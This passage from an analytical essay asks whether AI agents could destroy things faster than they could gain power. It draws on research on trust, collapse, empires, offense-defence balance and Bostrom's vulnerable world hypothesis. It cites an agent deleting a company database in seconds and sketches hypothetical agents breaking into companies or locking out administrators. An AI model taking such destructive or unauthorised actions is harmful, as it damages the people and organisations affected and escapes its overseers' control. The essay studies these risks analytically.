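Another weakness is that breaking one part stops a machine without destroying the rest of it. Suppose each of the 100 parts took a day to make. If a saboteur breaks one part in a minute, the owner needs only a day to replace it, because the other 99 still work. To make the owner spend 100 days on replacements, the saboteur has to break all 100 parts, which takes 100 minutes. That is still much faster than building them, but the number of actions grows with the damage. The argument from necessary parts therefore explains blackouts better than irreversible harm. Harm is irreversible only if the broken part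 is one that nobody can replace, such as the only key to an encrypted database, or if its failure ruins other things before anyone repairs it.

### Trust and the Seneca effect

Trust may also be quicker to destroy than to build. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1993) argued that this explains many conflicts over how society manages risk. In research on nuclear energy, he found that bad events lowered people's trust more than good events raised it. One reason is that bad events, such as accidents or lies, are easier to see than good management, which mostly consists of nothing going wrong.

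Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also examined the role of existing beliefs, which matters because nuclear power and modified food were both controversial, and someone who already distrusts an industry may give its failures more weight than its successes. The asymmetry may be weaker for risks that people choose to take, such as travel.

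If Slovic is right, an agent that needs people's trust to gain power will tend to gain it slowly and could lose it through one discovered lie. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are consistent with trust growing slowly, since experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval about twice as often as beginners. But the experienced users may have been more trusting from the start. Slovic's finding also concerns how much each event changes trust, not how long the change takes. And an administrator can give an agent a password with extensive access on its first day, before it has earned any trust.

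Ugo Bardi, a chemist who studies resource depletion, makes a broader claim in *A Seneca Collapse for the World's Human Population?* (2018). He uses the term "Seneca effect" for slow growth followed by rapid collapse, after the Roman philosopher Seneca's remark that "fortune is of sluggish growth, but ruin is rapid". The collapse is rapid because a decline in one part of a system speeds up the decline of others. For example, reindeer on St. Matthew Island, off Alaska, multiplied into the thousands and ate the vegetation faster than it could grow back. The herd then crashed to fewer than fifty, though Bardi notes that the data are limited.

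In another of Bardi's examples, the number of horses in the United States fell from more than 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as people switched to cars and tractors. That took 45 years, so a "rapid" decline here can take decades. Bardi doesn't claim the list of examples is exhaustive, and a list of known collapses can't show how often systems decline slowly or don't decline at all.

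In Resilience's *The Way Nature Works* (2017), Bardi calls the pattern "very common, even universal". Bardi's own modelling supports a narrower claim, that whether decline is faster than growth depends on the system's structure. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, 2018) starts with a model with only two stocks, natural resources and an economy that uses them up. In that model, production falls as fast as it rose. Decline becomes faster than growth in larger models, which add pollution and then a bureaucracy that drains the economy while its resources are running out.

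*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires, measuring each one's size by the number of present-day countries it covered. On average, they grew for the first 80% of their existence and then shrank somewhat, but were still close to their average size when they collapsed. This pattern resembles Bardi's curve. However, the average empire began at about two-thirds of its maximum size, so most of its growth had either happened earlier or consisted of taking over what somebody else had built. Even the slow side of the curve therefore includes a lot of power that someone gained quickly.

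Ciliberti also found that an empire's chance of collapsing didn't seem to depend on its age. Empires lasted 298 years on average, so an empire of any age had roughly a 29% chance of ending within the next century. Growth speed may matter more than age. *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* (2024) found that states that grow slowly tend to last longer, although the variation is huge.

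None of this is direct evidence about deliberate destruction. Reindeer herds and empires mostly collapse over years or centuries, through processes that nobody planned. The Seneca effect is relevant mainly when a system is already close to collapse, as Silicon Valley Bank was, because a small push can then do great damage.

### Copies, access and scale

The argument from necessary parts reverses when a system has copies and any one of them can keep it working, because an attacker then has to destroy them all. An attacker with an independent 90% chance of destroying each of ten copies has only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten. Making copies can also be much faster than destroying them. Someone can publish a document in a second, but once thousands of strangers have downloaded it, probably nobody can delete every copy.

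Differences in starting access also distort many comparisons. PocketOS's agent used an existing token, so it is misleading to compare its nine seconds with the months needed by a plotter who starts as an ordinary officer and has to recruit an army. People who already have authority can also gain power quickly, as the Emir of Kuwait did by announcing the suspension of parliament. An agent with an administrator's password could delete a company's accounts in a few minutes, or lock out all the other administrators in the same time.

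Scale matters at least as much. Deleting one company's database is a small harm compared with taking over a government, so the difference in time may come from the size of the target rather than the kind of harm. If an agent wanted to delete the data of 1,000 companies and needed two hours to break into each one, the break-ins would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. The deletions would add only two and a half hours, at nine seconds each.

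A hundred copies of the agent working at once could do the break-ins in 20 hours, but they would still face 1,000 chances of discovery. If each break-in had a 1% chance of setting off an alarm that warned all the other companies, the chance of finishing without an alarm would be about one in 23,000. Tempus's chance of finishing a 1,000-part watch without an interruption is calculated the same way. Large-scale destruction can itself be a long sequence in which one failure ruins the whole attempt.

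An attacker can avoid the long sequence if the 1,000 companies all keep their data with one supplier, where one password controls all of it. But such concentrated control would also make theft and takeover faster. Beanstalk's thief gained control quickly because a single vote decided where all the money went, and the thieves at Bybit needed only one approved transfer to take about $1.5 billion.

### Why fast incidents may seem more common

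People are more likely to hear about a harm if it happens quickly. When an agent deletes a database in nine seconds, it is easy to tell who was harmed and when, and the story is easy to report. If an agent spent four months corrupting a company's records, the company might never notice, or might blame its staff. Suppose 100 fast harms and 100 slow ones happen in a year, and 80 of the fast ones and 20 of the slow ones become public. Fast harms would then make up 80% of the known cases, even though the two kinds were equally common.

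Nobody knows what share of harms by AI agents gets reported, so we can't tell from known incidents which kind is more common. Anthropic's sample of tool calls avoids the bias towards dramatic stories, but it consists of single calls, so it would miss a harm made up of many innocent-looking ones. For governments, the V-Dem project scores countries every year, whether or not there is a crisis, and most of the recent declines it found in democracies were gradual.

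News reports also tend to time deletions and takeovers differently. For a deletion, they give the seconds it took to execute. For a takeover, they often include the years of preparation and the years in power afterwards. Comparing the nine-second deletion at PocketOS with Viktor Orbán's 16 years in office makes destruction look about 56 million times as fast, but the 16 years are how long he held power, not how long he took to gain it.

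### How investment changes the balance

Military theorists have long asked whether attack is easier than defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the answer can change as both sides invest more. One of their models concerns software flaws. An attacker benefits from finding a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. If the software has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them at random while the defender finds D, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

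A × (N − D) / N

Setting N to 100 gives the figures below. The last column shows how many flaws an attacker must find, on average, to get one the defender has missed.

| Flaws the defender finds | Flaws only the attacker knows, if both sides find equally many | Finds needed for one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | About 1 | 100 |

At first, more effort on both sides helps the attacker, because there are many flaws and the two sides mostly find different ones. Later it helps the defender, who by then has found nearly all of them. An attacker who finds one flaw a day would need about a day of preparation against the weakest defender in the table and 100 days against the strongest. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a small defending army leaves gaps in its line and a large enough one can cover the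 whole border.

They also describe missile defence as an exception. Suppose ten missiles attack a ship, which fires two interceptors at each, and every interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 9% chance of getting through, so on average 0.9 missiles do. If both sides fire ten times as many, nine get through on average. The defender probably can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

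The main objection to the software model is that real defenders may never reach the last row of the table. The model has only one round, no new flaws appear during it, and a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, programmers add flaws with new code, and customers may take months to install a repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the basic pattern, but they say they haven't explored this in depth.

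Even if the model is right, it can't explain why destruction would be faster than gaining power, because it concerns attack in general. An attacker could use the same flaw to delete a company's database, steal it or take control of the company's computers, and better defence would slow all three.

### Cheap mass destruction

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a stronger argument for an asymmetry. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Sooner or later the secret would have spread, and some people would have used it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at preventing individuals from doing harm or at cooperating with each other. He defines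 devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

In Bostrom's argument, the danger comes from many people each being able to destroy a city. If ten million people could do so, and one in 100,000 of them wanted to, 100 cities would be at risk. For one person, building hundreds of bombs and getting them to hundreds of cities would still be "a formidable endeavor", even if making a single bomb were easy. Attempts to gain power wouldn't add up in the same way, because 100 people who each tried to take over the world would get in each other's way.

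In another of Bostrom's scenarios, a single team of five semi-skilled people works for a year and releases a biological agent that kills billions. This is an exception to the rule that wide destruction needs wide access, because a harm that spreads by itself can reach people its makers could not. The scale of the harm would also no longer depend on the number of actions taken. Even in this imagined case, though, only the execution would be fast, because the team would need a year to prepare.

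The economist Robin Hanson replied in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see anyone present a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage through guns, germs, hacking or any other such means, although many people in technology believe they can. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely scenarios.

Hanson is right to ask for data, but the lack of a past trend offers limited reassurance about a new technology. In the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra's successor cut the median time for a complete attack by almost two-thirds. This result compares only two models on an undefended network, and it shows that breaking in became faster, which would help thieves as much as saboteurs. Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident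 that it is false.

### Equal scale and equal access

The most defensible version of the claim is that an agent can usually destroy something sooner than it could gain lasting control of something equally large, given the same starting access. "Lasting" matters because an agent has to keep defending its control, whereas a deleted database stays deleted after the agent stops.

The claim also makes logical sense for a single target, because anyone who fully controls a thing can usually destroy it with one more action. Destroying it therefore shouldn't take much longer than gaining control of it, and may not require control at all, since someone can smash a server without being able to run it. Copies are the main exception, because an agent could control a company completely and still be unable to delete the backups that another firm keeps.

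Andon Labs' test of 15 AI-run businesses comes close to a fair comparison, because doubling a business's $1,000 and losing it involve the same scale and access. None of the businesses made a profit in 77 hours, but a single bad payment could presumably have lost the whole $1,000 in seconds. The attack in Ukraine also supports the claim that destruction is faster than gaining power, because the hackers' access was enough to switch off the power but not to keep control of the grid. Payne's nuclear games support it too, since a model could launch a full strike on the first turn, but they are weaker evidence because the researcher wrote the rules.

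Theft counts against the claim that destruction is faster than gaining power. Bybit's attackers could have destroyed the cryptocurrency by sending it to an address that nobody can use, but that would have required a transfer, just as stealing it did. Beanstalk's thief could have used the borrowed votes to destroy the deposits instead of taking them, but would have saved no time. Destruction is almost no faster than taking wealth that can move in one transfer, though it is still faster than using that wealth, because stolen money is slow to spend, as the Bitfinex thief found.

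Elected leaders who weaken democracy are harder to classify, because they gain power by destroying the limits on it. Orbán began with a large majority in parliament, yet Hungary took about eight years to go from a liberal democracy to an autocracy with elections. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties are partly independent of each other, so a leader has to weaken many of them, and people can repair the damage in the meantime. In such cases the destruction is as slow as the gain in power.
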